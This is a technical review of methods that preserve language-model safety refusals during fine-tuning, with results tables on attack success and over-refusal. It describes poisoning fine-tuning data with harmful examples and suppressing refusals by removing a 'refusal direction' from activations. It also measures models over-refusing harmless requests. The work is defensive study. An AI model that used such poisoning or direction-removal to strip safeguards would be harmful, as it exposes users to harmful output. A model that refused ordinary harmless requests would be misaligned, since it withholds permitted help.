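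Alssum and colleagues penalize changes in the last hidden state, the internal vector from which a language model computes its next-token scores. For each of the customer's prompts $x$, they add $\beta\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta^{\text{safe}}}(x)\|^2$ to the loss, where $h_\theta(x)$ is the last hidden state of the model being fine-tuned and $h_{\theta^{\text{safe}}}(x)$ is that of a frozen copy of the aligned model. The provider keeps that copy but no safety data.

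Li and Hoiem warned that new images may sample the old task's domain poorly. The problem is worse when the new data is a file of math problems, which contains no harmful requests. LwF can then protect refusals only indirectly, by keeping the model's processing of math problems close to the original, which leaves less room for other behavior to change.

### A-GEM: blocking steps that weaken refusals

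A-GEM stores refusals and uses them to check each training step, but does not train on them directly. It simplifies GEM (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), which blocks any step that would raise the loss on the stored examples of any single earlier task. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced these separate checks with one check on the average loss, which is much faster.

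At each step the method computes two gradients, $g_{\text{user}}$ on a batch of the customer's data and $g_{\text{safe}}$ on a batch of stored refusals. Training moves the weights against the gradient. If the dot product of the two gradients is zero or positive, the customer's step doesn't raise the refusal loss, and it goes ahead unchanged. If the dot product is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

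$$\tilde{g} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Take an invented model with two weights, where $g_{\text{user}} = (3, 1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (-1, 1)$. The dot product is $-3 + 1 = -2$, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of $g_{\text{safe}}$ is 2, which gives

$$\tilde{g} = (3,1) - \frac{-2}{2}(-1,1) = (3,1) + (-1,1) = (2,2)$$

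The new gradient is perpendicular to $g_{\text{safe}}$, since their dot product is $-2 + 2 = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would have lowered the customer's loss by about 1.0 and raised the refusal loss by about 0.2. The corrected step lowers the customer's loss by about 0.8 and leaves the refusal loss unchanged. If $g_{\text{safe}}$ had been $(1, 1)$ instead, its dot product with the original gradient would have been 4, and A-GEM would have left that gradient unchanged.

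These figures are approximations that hold for small steps. Alssum and colleagues write that the projection ensures the refusal loss doesn't rise, but this is too strong, because a real step has a finite size and the check uses only a random batch of refusals. If the refusal loss does rise, A-GEM has no term that lowers it again.

A longer sequence would add another problem. When safety is the only earlier task, the average loss over earlier tasks is just the refusal loss. After eight customer tasks, the average would also include their losses, so it could hold steady while the refusal loss rose and the loss on another task fell. GEM would detect this because it checks each earlier task separately. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that GEM guards better against the worst case for any single task.

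### DER and Refresh Learning: training on stored refusals

DER keeps stored examples in the training mix and also stores the old model's raw output scores, or logits. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, introduced it for image classifiers. In the safety version, the buffer holds $N$ harmful prompts $x_k$, their refusals, and the logits $z_k$ that the aligned model produced before the customer's tuning. The loss is

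$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \|f_\theta(x_k) - z_k\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's answers, and $f_\theta(x_k)$ is the current model's logits on a stored prompt. The buffer is 5% the size of the customer's data, or 250 refusals for math and movie reviews and 500 for code.

Logits carry much more information than the text of a refusal because a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary at every position. The text "I cannot help with that" only teaches the model that "I" comes first, whereas the logits also preserve how far below "I" the aligned model ranked "Sure" and "Here". Matching these logits resembles the constraint that Qi and colleagues placed on the first five tokens, but they applied theirs to the customer's data, while DER uses stored refusals. Buzzega and colleagues preferred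 logits to probabilities because converting logits into probabilities loses information.

The original DER fills its buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far an equal chance of being in it. That would be a poor choice for safety over a long sequence. After 10,000 alignment examples and eight tasks of 5,000 examples each, a buffer of 250 would hold only about 50 alignment examples. Alssum and colleagues avoid this by filling the buffer only with refusals, and a provider using DER on a sequence would have to do the same.

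Refresh Learning also replays stored refusals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, a different team from the one behind TRACE, added an unlearning step to each round of training:

$$\theta' = \theta + \gamma F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \text{noise}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')$$

The first update has a plus sign, so it makes the model slightly worse on the current batch. The factor $F^{-1}$ keeps weights that are important to the old task from moving far. The method then measures the gradient at this worsened point $\theta'$ and applies it to the original weights $\theta$. Wang, Li and colleagues show that this approximately favors flat regions, where small changes in the weights don't change the loss much. They measured 81% extra running time, even with the unlearning step in only every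 second round.

The safety version of the method mixes stored refusals with the customer's examples in each batch, so it amounts to ordinary replay plus unlearning. Alssum and colleagues did not run ordinary replay alone on clean data, so we can't tell from their results whether the unlearning helped there.

### MagMax: merging after the training

MagMax does not interfere with training. Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues (2024), in *MAGMAX*, tune a model on the tasks in order and save its weights after each one. For each save, they compute a task vector, the difference from the pretrained weights. They then build one merged vector by choosing, for each weight, the largest change in absolute size. Here is an invented case with three weights:

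| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from pretrained after alignment | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Change from pretrained after the customer's task | +0.1 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Merged | +0.4 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The second row includes the alignment change because the customer's tuning starts from the aligned model. The tuning had undone most of that change in weight 1, and the merge restores it. In weight 2, the merge keeps the damage because the tuning had pushed the weight far in the opposite direction from alignment. The method then multiplies the merged vector by a constant, 0.5 in the original image experiments, and adds it to the pretrained weights.

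The rule treats all tasks alike, so a provider cannot give safety more weight than the customer's task. *Tunable MAGMAX* (2026) extends the method to allow such preferences.

### Results on clean data

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after one customer task with no harmful data. Each cell gives the ASR, then the task score, both in percent.

| Method | GSM8K (math) | SST2 (reviews) | Code |
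|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

All six methods were safer than plain tuning on every task. Only the three methods with stored refusals kept the ASR below 2% throughout. On clean data, access to real refusals seems to matter more than how the method uses them.

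By these numbers, A-GEM did at least as well as DER. It scored higher on all three tasks, and its ASR was never more than 0.9 points above DER's. DER ranks first because of its results on the poisoned data.

The EWC results show how hard it is to choose one penalty strength, $\lambda$, for different tasks. On math the ASR stayed at 44.8%, so the penalty was too weak to protect refusals. On code the model solved only 14 of 164 problems, compared with 34 after plain tuning, so the penalty was probably too strong for learning. Alssum and colleagues write that they fixed the training settings across tasks, which may include $\lambda$. A sweep over $\lambda$ for each task would show how much of these results is due to EWC itself and how much to the choice of $\lambda$. A later experiment with three domains in a row also includes EWC.

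Method rankings from image classification don't carry over to safety. MagMax averaged 74.5% accuracy on the image benchmarks of Marczak and colleagues, compared with 72.4% for LwF. In the safety test on math, MagMax had an attack success rate of 16.0%, compared with 2.7% for LwF.

Plain tuning on SST2 damaged safety far less than plain tuning on the other two tasks, possibly because SST2's answers are single labels, which give the model no practice in writing long, helpful responses. The tuned model may also sometimes answer a harmful request with "negative", which the judge would count as safe. Reading some of the responses would show whether this happens.

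Most differences in the task scores are too small to rank the methods. Alssum and colleagues write that DER and A-GEM lost less than 2 points, but their table shows losses of 2.8 and 2.2 points on math. With 500 test problems, the standard error of such a difference is up to about 2.7 points, so both losses could be noise. DER's loss on code amounts to three problems. Refresh Learning's 8.1-point drop on movie reviews and EWC's drop on code are well outside that noise.

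### Harmful examples in the customer's data

Of the continual-learning methods, Alssum and colleagues tested only DER, A-GEM and LwF on poisoned data. They dropped Refresh Learning because its performance fell on movie reviews, although it had the lowest ASR of all the methods on clean data. They added three defenses designed for fine-tuning.

SafeInstr mixes refusals into the customer's data as ordinary training examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) introduced the method and found that adding a few hundred safety examples made instruction-tuned models noticeably safer, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests.

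*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training steps on safety data and steps on the customer's data. Alternating alone helped less when fewer steps went to safety. The harmful score was 51.6% with no safety steps, 48.4% when one step in ten went to safety, and 46.0% with an even split. Lisa therefore adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the weights at the last switch, which limits how far either phase can move the model. This is like EWC with changes to every weight penalized equally and the anchor point moved at every switch.

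*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) edits the adapter after training and needs no safety data. For each layer, it subtracts the pretrained weights from the aligned ones to get an alignment matrix, then projects the adapter's update onto the directions of that matrix. If the projected update differs from the original by more than a set threshold, it replaces the original in that layer.

Here are the results for Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful examples, again as ASR and task score:

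| Method | GSM8K (math) | SST2 (reviews) | Code | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 | 80.6 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 94.7 | 7.2 / 19.5 | 6.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 / 20.0 | 6.6 / 95.1 | 1.2 / 17.1 | 3.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4 / 23.0 | 72.4 / 94.7 | 35.5 / 18.3 | 44.1 |
| DER | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 | 3.3 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 | 12.8 |
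| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.3 | 3.0 |

DER and Lisa are practically tied on safety at this level of poisoning. DER solved four more of the 164 code problems, and Lisa did slightly better on movie reviews. The claim that DER outperforms existing defenses is fair for SafeInstr and Safe LoRA, but this table doesn't support it for Lisa.

Safe LoRA did much worse here than in the original experiments. Hsu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 purely harmful examples, and with Safe LoRA the model's harmfulness score stayed at about 1.1 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). Part of the difference may come from the threshold, which Alssum and colleagues don't report. The alignment matrix may also be less effective here because it comes from a small supervised stage rather than Meta's full alignment of the chat model.

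A-GEM's ASR rose from 0.9% to 16.6% on math. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between harmful examples and refusals, which gradient projection is known to handle badly. The rise may occur because A-GEM removes only the part of the harmful gradient that directly opposes the average refusal gradient, and the rest can still train the model to comply.

The LwF row looks wrong. Its ASR is the same as in the clean condition on all three tasks, as are its scores on math and movie reviews. No other method has a single ASR in common between the two tables. The likeliest explanation is that the same results went into both, in which case one of the two conditions has no valid LwF numbers. The results at higher levels of poison make the row more doubtful. Here is the ASR on GSM8K as the harmful share rises:

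| Method | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| LwF | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |

LwF shows no damage at 10% but collapses at 20%. The sudden change could be real, but an error in the 10% result would also explain it. Alssum and colleagues attribute the collapse to harmful data that is too different from what the aligned teacher saw in training. LwF also has no refusals to counteract the harmful answers. I would not rely on its good results until someone repeats the run.

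### Why DER came first

DER's advantage is that it kept the attack success rate low in every setting tested. When 30% of the math training data was harmful, the attack success rate was 4.8%, even though the data contained 1,500 harmful examples and DER had only 250 stored refusals. The model also solved 20.6% of the math problems, compared with 18.6% under Lisa.

Alssum and colleagues tested DER, Lisa and LwF on two more models, using only the math task and presumably the default 10% of harmful data. On Mistral-7B, the ASR was 7.1% with DER, 19.5% with Lisa and 83.7% after plain tuning, and DER and Lisa solved about the same share of problems. On Gemma-2B, Lisa was safer than DER, with an ASR of 0.6% against 4.0%, but it solved only 21.0% of the problems. DER solved 32.6%, slightly more than plain tuning. So the finding extends to other model families, at least on math.

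Comparison with the other methods suggests that DER works because it trains toward the aligned model's behavior on real harmful requests throughout the update, so it can correct drift that has already happened. LwF copies the aligned model's internal states but uses no stored refusals, and it fails when there is a lot of poisoned data. A-GEM uses stored refusals only as a check, and its protection weakens at 10% poison.

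It is less clear how much the logits help beyond the refusals themselves. SafeInstr is the closest method to DER without logits, and its ASR was higher than DER's by 3.5 points on math, 0.5 on movie reviews and 5.5 on code. This is some evidence that the logits help, but the two methods may also weight the safety examples differently, so it isn't a clean test. A later study over three tasks properly separates the effect of the logits from that of the refusals.

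### The cost in refused harmless requests

Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest and two parts of OR-Bench, using another classifier to detect refusals. The over-refusal rate (ORR) below is the average over these three collections for Llama-2-7B with 10% poison.

| Method | GSM8K (math) | SST2 (reviews) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Lisa | 18.0 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
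| DER | 14.4 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| LwF | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

DER raised the ORR from about 1% to between 9% and 16%. On math, the model refused 13 more of every hundred harmless requests and fulfilled 74 fewer of every hundred harmful ones. Many providers would accept that tradeoff, at least if their customers rarely ask about such topics. Lisa raised the ORR more than DER on math and code, for about the same safety. LwF looks far better than either, but its numbers come from the same doubtful condition.

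The table doesn't give the aligned model's ORR before the customer's tuning, so readers can't tell whether DER made the model more cautious or only preserved its existing caution. The 1% ORR after plain tuning is a poor reference point because that model also complies with most harmful requests. The average can also hide a wide gap between ORR on XSTest and on the hard part of OR-Bench.

DER's buffer probably contributes to the problem. The alignment data had as many harmless lookalikes as harmful requests, but the buffer stores only harmful prompts with their refusals, so replay trains the model to refuse without training it to tell the two kinds apart. Storing some of the harmless examples, with their logits, would be easy to test. It might not be enough, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay included harmless compliance and still left Mistral-7B refusing most harmless requests.

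Another option is to store fewer refusals. With 50 in the buffer instead of 250, DER's ASR on math data poisoned with 500 harmful examples rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%, and the model solved 21.8% of the problems instead of 20.8%. If over-refusal grows with the number of safety examples, as in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a model trained with the smaller buffer should also refuse fewer harmless requests, but Alssum and colleagues measured the ORR only with the full buffer.

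## Replayed refusals against replayed model outputs across three tasks

A stored refusal can train a model either to write the refusal or to reproduce the aligned model's logits on it. Alssum and colleagues got their best results after one update by matching logits, but they had no clean comparison with training on the refusals alone. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made that comparison in October 2026, over three tasks in a row.

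Training on the refusals lowered the attack success rate (ASR) far below the base model's, but the models then refused many more harmless requests. Matching the logits kept both the ASR and the refusal rate on harmless requests close to where they started. Which result is better depends mostly on how safe the model was initially.

### Three tasks, six orders and one buffer

The two main models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are more than two years old, but they are useful to compare because they start with opposite faults. Before further tuning, Mistral fulfilled 52.1% of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, and Llama fulfilled 5.8%. On 500 harmless requests from the hard part of OR-Bench, the over-refusal rate (ORR) was 13.0% for Mistral and 72.4% for Llama. One classifier judges whether an answer is harmful, and another, WildGuard, labels refusals.

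The models learn three of the TRACE tasks (Python code, German news and school science questions) in all six orders. Each task adds a rank-16 LoRA adapter on four attention matrices per layer, trained for three epochs on top of the earlier adapters.

The safety buffer holds the same 500 WildJailbreak prompts throughout the sequence. It pairs 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. The buffer has no examples from earlier tasks, so the study tests replay only as a way to retain safety.

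### One loss with two coefficients

All the methods use the same loss with different coefficients:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logits}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the current task. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{logits}}$ measures how far the model's logits on the buffer examples are from the base model's, which the experimenters compute once and store. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the stored answers. Setting each coefficient to 0 or 1 gives four conditions:

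| Condition | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Effect of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | None |
| ER (experience replay) | 0 | 1 | The model learns to write the stored answers |
| DER | 1 | 0 | The model learns to reproduce the base model's logits |
| DER++ | 1 | 1 | Both |

Suppose that, on a stored harmful prompt, the base model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a refusal opening and 0.3 to "Sure". ER pushes the refusal probability toward 1. DER pulls it back to 0.7 whenever the new task moves it away, and DER++ settles between the two.

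Buzzega and colleagues added true labels in DER++ to correct for bias in the stored logits. Their buffer kept the logits that the network produced when it met each example during training, so some came from a network biased toward a recent task. Here the logits all come from the base model, so there is no such bias. But a base model that fulfills half of all harmful requests is also a poor teacher, and the stored refusals can correct it in much the same way.

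Runs with a buffer take 1,032 training steps per task, against 936 for plain ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore also ran a version of plain tuning with the same batching and number of steps as the buffer runs. It changed the mean ASR by at most 3.3 points and the mean ORR by at most 2.9, far too little to explain the main results.

### What three ordinary tasks did to the models

Plain sequential tuning raised Mistral's ASR from 52.1% to a mean of 68.7% over the six task orders, and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. The final ASR varied a great deal with the order, from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama.

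Much of that spread follows the position of the science questions. Each cell gives the final ASR of the two orders that put them in that place:

| Position of the science questions | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| First | 57.9 and 62.5 | 19.6 and 27.9 |
| Second | 67.1 and 73.8 | 24.6 and 33.8 |
| Third | 74.6 and 76.2 | 43.3 and 52.1 |

On Llama, training on science questions first raised the ASR only to 10.4%, so the task is not especially harmful in itself. Its effect depends on the training before it, and later tasks may hide part of that effect. In one Mistral sequence, the ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the third task, although that task had no refusals to learn from. Perhaps the model began answering harmful requests with text too useless for the judge to count as harmful. This would be easy to check because the study's public repository includes the models' responses.

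The six trajectories also show how far the damage accumulates over successive tasks. Mean ASR on Mistral rose from 52.1% to 64.3% after one task and 70.8% after two, then fell to 68.7% after three. On Llama it rose from 5.8% to 23.2%, 29.7% and 33.5%. The first task accounted for about three quarters of the total increase on Mistral and nearly two thirds on Llama. The later two tasks added about 10 points on Llama and a net 4 or so on Mistral.

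This loss also occurs when a model is trained on one task in stages. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split the Python data into three parts and trained on them in turn, using a third of the examples and a third of the steps for each. The ASR rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, close to the average for the mixed sequences.

The tuned models also refused fewer harmless requests. Mean ORR on OR-Bench-hard fell from 13.0% to 4.0% on Mistral and from 72.4% to 12.3% on Llama. Someone who used Llama only for harmless work might well prefer the tuned model. Per hundred requests of each kind, tuned Llama fulfilled 27.7 more harmful requests and refused 60.1 fewer harmless ones than the base model. If both kinds were equally common, the base model would be better only if one harmful answer did more damage than about 2.2 needless refusals.

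That trade-off depends heavily on the choice of test. On XSTest, where Llama already refused few harmless requests, its ORR fell only from 4.8% to 4.1%, so the tuning brought almost no benefit to offset the harm.

### Refusals against logits

The table compares the four conditions after three tasks, averaged over the three task orders in which the study ran all four. Plain tuning looks a little worse here than it does over all six orders because two of these three end with science questions.

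| Condition | Mistral ASR | Mistral ORR, XSTest | Mistral ORR, OR-Bench-hard | Llama ASR | Llama ORR, XSTest | Llama ORR, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| ER | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| DER | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| DER++ | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

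Only DER retained safety in the strict sense. It left Llama within 3 points of the base model on all three measures. With DER, Mistral ended about 5 points below its base ASR and 5 points above its base ORR on OR-Bench-hard. ER on Mistral is better described as a second round of safety training, since it removed nearly all of the model's initial harmful compliance.

This also explains a difference from the one-update results, where Alssum and colleagues got an ASR of 0.5% with DER after clean math data. Mistral stayed at 46.7% here. The two results come from different tests, but also from different teacher models. Alssum and colleagues' aligned model had just finished training on 10,000 safety examples, whereas Mistral's base model fulfills half of the HarmBench requests. DER pulls a model back toward its teacher, including the teacher's faults, and on Llama it preserved a tendency to refuse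 three quarters of the hard harmless requests.

Mistral's low ASR under ER came mostly from refusing anything that looks risky. Under DER++ it was a little less cautious, but it still refused 60.5% of the OR-Bench-hard requests.

On Llama, ER is hard to recommend because DER++ had practically the same ASR and refused fewer harmless requests on both tests. The choice is then between DER and DER++, and depends on whether 3.5 fewer harmful answers per hundred are worth 6 more refusals per hundred on XSTest. The choice is harder on Mistral, where going from DER to DER++ lowers the ASR by 39.6 points but raises the ORR on OR-Bench-hard by 42.4 points.

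### The interaction, worked by hand

The study tests all four combinations of the two replay terms, so we can measure whether their effects are additive. The interaction between the terms on Mistral's ASR, calculated from the table, is +29.0 points.

Training on the stored answers alone lowered the ASR from 69.6% to 1.0%, a change of −68.6 points. Matching logits alone lowered it from 69.6% to 46.7%, a change of −22.9. If the effects added up, DER++ would end at

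$$69.6 - 68.6 - 22.9 = -21.9$$

The real result was 7.1%, and the interaction is the gap between the two:

$$7.1 - (-21.9) = 29.0$$

An ASR of −21.9% is impossible because a rate can't fall below zero. Even if DER++ had stopped every harmful answer, the interaction would have been +21.9, so this limit accounts for most of the 29.0 points. On Llama, the interaction is +33.6, and the limit accounts for 32.2 of those points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado say that these numbers describe the measured scales and don't identify a mechanism.

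Comparing proportions avoids the problem. On Mistral, matching logits cut harmful answers to about two thirds of the number under plain tuning. The same proportional effect on top of ER would have lowered ER's ASR from 1.0% to about 0.7%. Instead, the ASR rose to 7.1%, so the logits worked against the refusals on Mistral. On Llama, the ASR rose only from 1.2% to 1.4%, which is too small a change to support a conclusion.

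The interaction on over-refusal is easier to trust because it isn't limited by a floor at 0% or a ceiling at 100%. On XSTest, ER raised Mistral's ORR by 25.2 points and DER raised it by 5.1. Adding both increases to the 2.8% under plain tuning predicts 33.1% for DER++, but the actual rate was 17.3%. The gap for Llama is about the same size. Matching the base model's logits prevented roughly half of the expected rise in refusals.

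### Task scores and the mix of the buffer

Replay barely reduced the models' task scores. On Python code, Mistral scored between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four conditions, compared with 9.8 before tuning, and Llama scored between 52.8 and 53.9, compared with 7.3. Mean forgetting, the average drop from best to final score on the two tasks not trained last, was at most 1.2 points with replay and 2.3 points under plain tuning.

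Plain tuning caused much less forgetting here than LoRA did in TRACE, though these sequences have three tasks instead of eight and the base models are newer. Because the forgetting is so small, someone who looked only at the task scores would have seen four equally successful models, even though one refused two thirds of the hard harmless requests and another refused almost none.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried a buffer with 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, using DER++ on Mistral in two of the orders:

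| Order and measure | 350 harmful, 150 harmless | 250 harmful, 250 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Second order, ASR | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| Second order, ORR on OR-Bench-hard | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| Second order, ORR on XSTest | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| Third order, ASR | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Third order, ORR on OR-Bench-hard | 64.6 | 50.0 |
| Third order, ORR on XSTest | 17.6 | 16.8 |

More harmless examples reduced over-refusal on the hard test, but the model still refused about half of those requests, nearly four times the base rate. Results on XSTest hardly changed. ASR rose by 13 requests out of 240 in one task order and by 3 in the other. With two orders and one seed, the safest conclusion is that the buffer's balance matters and an even split doesn't solve the problem.

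### Other seeds, other tests and a third model

The main results use a single random seed, 42, but the first task order was also run with two more. Averaged over the three seeds, Mistral's ASR in that order was 75.3% under plain tuning, 1.1% with ER and 45.4% with DER. Under plain tuning, its standard deviation was 1.3 points across seeds and 10.1 across the three orders in the factorial comparison. On Llama, these figures were 2.5 and 16.8. A study with many seeds but only one task order would therefore get consistent numbers that could still be far from the average over orders.

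Plain tuning also reduced safety on three other collections of harmful requests, though by different amounts. Averaged over the same six orders, Llama's ASR rose to 33.5% on HarmBench but only to 12.8% on AdvBench. With DER++, Llama's ASR ended below the base model's on every collection except the harmful part of OR-Bench, where it rose from 4.1% to 4.7%. Even there, DER++ prevented nearly all of the damage from plain tuning.

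Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's open chat model from 2024, was much more resistant. Plain tuning raised its ASR from 2.1% to a mean of 8.5% over the six orders. The study ran all four conditions on Gemma in the first order only:

| Measure | Base model | Plain | ER | DER | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 2.1 | 15.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| ORR, XSTest | 16.0 | 18.0 | 26.8 | 17.2 | 16.8 |
| ORR, OR-Bench-hard | 79.0 | 60.6 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 78.6 |

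As before, over-refusal is well above the base model's with ER and close to it with DER. The three replay methods differ by only three harmful answers out of 240, which is too few to rank them by ASR. The results do show that any of the three is enough to protect a model like this from three ordinary tasks.

### Safe LoRA after every task

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied Safe LoRA, which edits adapters after training, to the finished plain runs. From the alignment matrix $V$ of each weight matrix, the method computes

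$$P = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. It replaces the adapter's update $\Delta W$ with $P\,\Delta W$ if the cosine similarity between the two is at most a threshold $\tau$.

With $\tau = 0.5$, Llama's mean ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, and its ORR on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. They interpret this as the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal that occurs with replay. A simpler reading is that the edit undid about half of the tuning. The base model's ASR was 5.8% and its ORR was 72.4%, so the ASR went 55% of the way back to its starting value and the ORR went 53%.

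The formula makes this plausible, because $P$ is not an exact projection. Hsu and colleagues introduced it as an approximation that is about 250 times faster to compute. An exact projection keeps some directions of the update and deletes the others, whereas $P$ multiplies each direction by $\sigma^2 / \|V\|_F$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the alignment change in that direction. This factor is at most the largest $\sigma$, so if alignment changed a matrix only slightly, $P$ shrinks the whole update.

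In an invented example, the matrix $V$ has 0.3 and 0.4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $\|V\|_F = 0.5$, and $P$ has 0.18 and 0.32 on its diagonal. An update of $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.18, 0.32)$. The two updates point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.96, but the new one is about a quarter as long.

The results for Mistral fit this reading. At $\tau = 0.5$ the method didn't lower the mean ASR, which was 72.4% compared with 69.6% for plain tuning. In a separate run of the first task order, thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave ASRs of 77.5%, 72.9% and 77.5%. At 1.0, where every matrix qualifies for replacement, the ASR dropped to 50.4%, close to the base model's 52.1%. The study didn't measure task scores after the edit, so it is unclear whether the model kept its new skills.

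In the original experiments, editing every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on purely harmful data brought its ASR back to 3.03%, the same as the base model's. Its general conversation score was within 0.03 points of the base model's. Hsu and colleagues present this as evidence that the edit preserves safety and usefulness, but the model would score the same if the edit had removed almost all of the fine-tuning update.

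The better evidence for selective editing comes from dialogue summaries with some harmful examples mixed in. Editing only seven layers cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 45.5% to 8.8% and left the summary score at about 50%. This shows that a selective edit can work after one update, but the right threshold varies by model. About 11% of the layers needed editing in Llama-2 and 35% in Llama-3, while the sequential study used one untuned threshold for both of its models.

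Training in sequence adds another difficulty, because each adapter in the plain runs was trained on top of the earlier, unedited adapters but sits on top of edited ones after the edit. A fairer test would edit each adapter as soon as its task ends and train the next one on the result.

### Why keeping the refusal direction did not predict safety

Models seem to represent refusal in a simple way, which suggests a quicker check than testing hundreds of prompts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's internal activations on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones to get a "refusal direction". In 13 open chat models, removing this direction from the activations largely stopped refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the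 health benefits of yoga.

If refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, tuning might destroy safety by rotating that direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the direction during tuning on reasoning and dialogue data. It drifted in all three of their models, most sharply in the first epoch. They added a loss term that penalizes changes in the projection of each training example's activations onto the original direction. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the decline in safety without hurting task scores, but a strong one lowered task performance.

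They conclude that drift is one cause of the safety loss. Their experiment supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because the penalty also restrains the activations in general, and that alone could protect refusals.

The four replay conditions are a harder test of the idea because they changed the direction and the ASR separately. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed the direction from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts at one layer of each model, then measured its cosine similarity to the base model's direction, where 1 means unchanged and 0 means perpendicular. They also removed each tuned model's own direction and counted how many of the model's refusals of 60 other harmful prompts disappeared.

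| Model and condition | Cosine to base direction | HarmBench ASR | Harmful prompts refused | Share of refusals that removal eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 1.000 | 52.1% | 72% | 42% |
| Mistral, Plain | 0.737 | 69.6% | 15% | −29% |
| Mistral, ER | 0.718 | 1.0% | 99% | 19% |
| Mistral, DER | 0.976 | 46.7% | 70% | 32% |
| Mistral, DER++ | 0.960 | 7.1% | 94% | 30% |
| Llama, base | 1.000 | 5.8% | 97% | 69% |
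| Llama, Plain | 0.891 | 38.3% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama, ER | 0.827 | 1.2% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama, DER | 0.995 | 4.9% | 98% | 71% |
| Llama, DER++ | 0.992 | 1.4% | 95% | 54% |

On Mistral, plain tuning and ER turned the direction by almost the same angle, 43 and 44 degrees, but the plainly tuned model fulfilled 69.6% of the harmful requests and the ER model 1.0%. DER and DER++ both kept the direction nearly in place, but their ASRs were 46.7% and 7.1%. How far the direction turned therefore did not predict which of these four models were safe.

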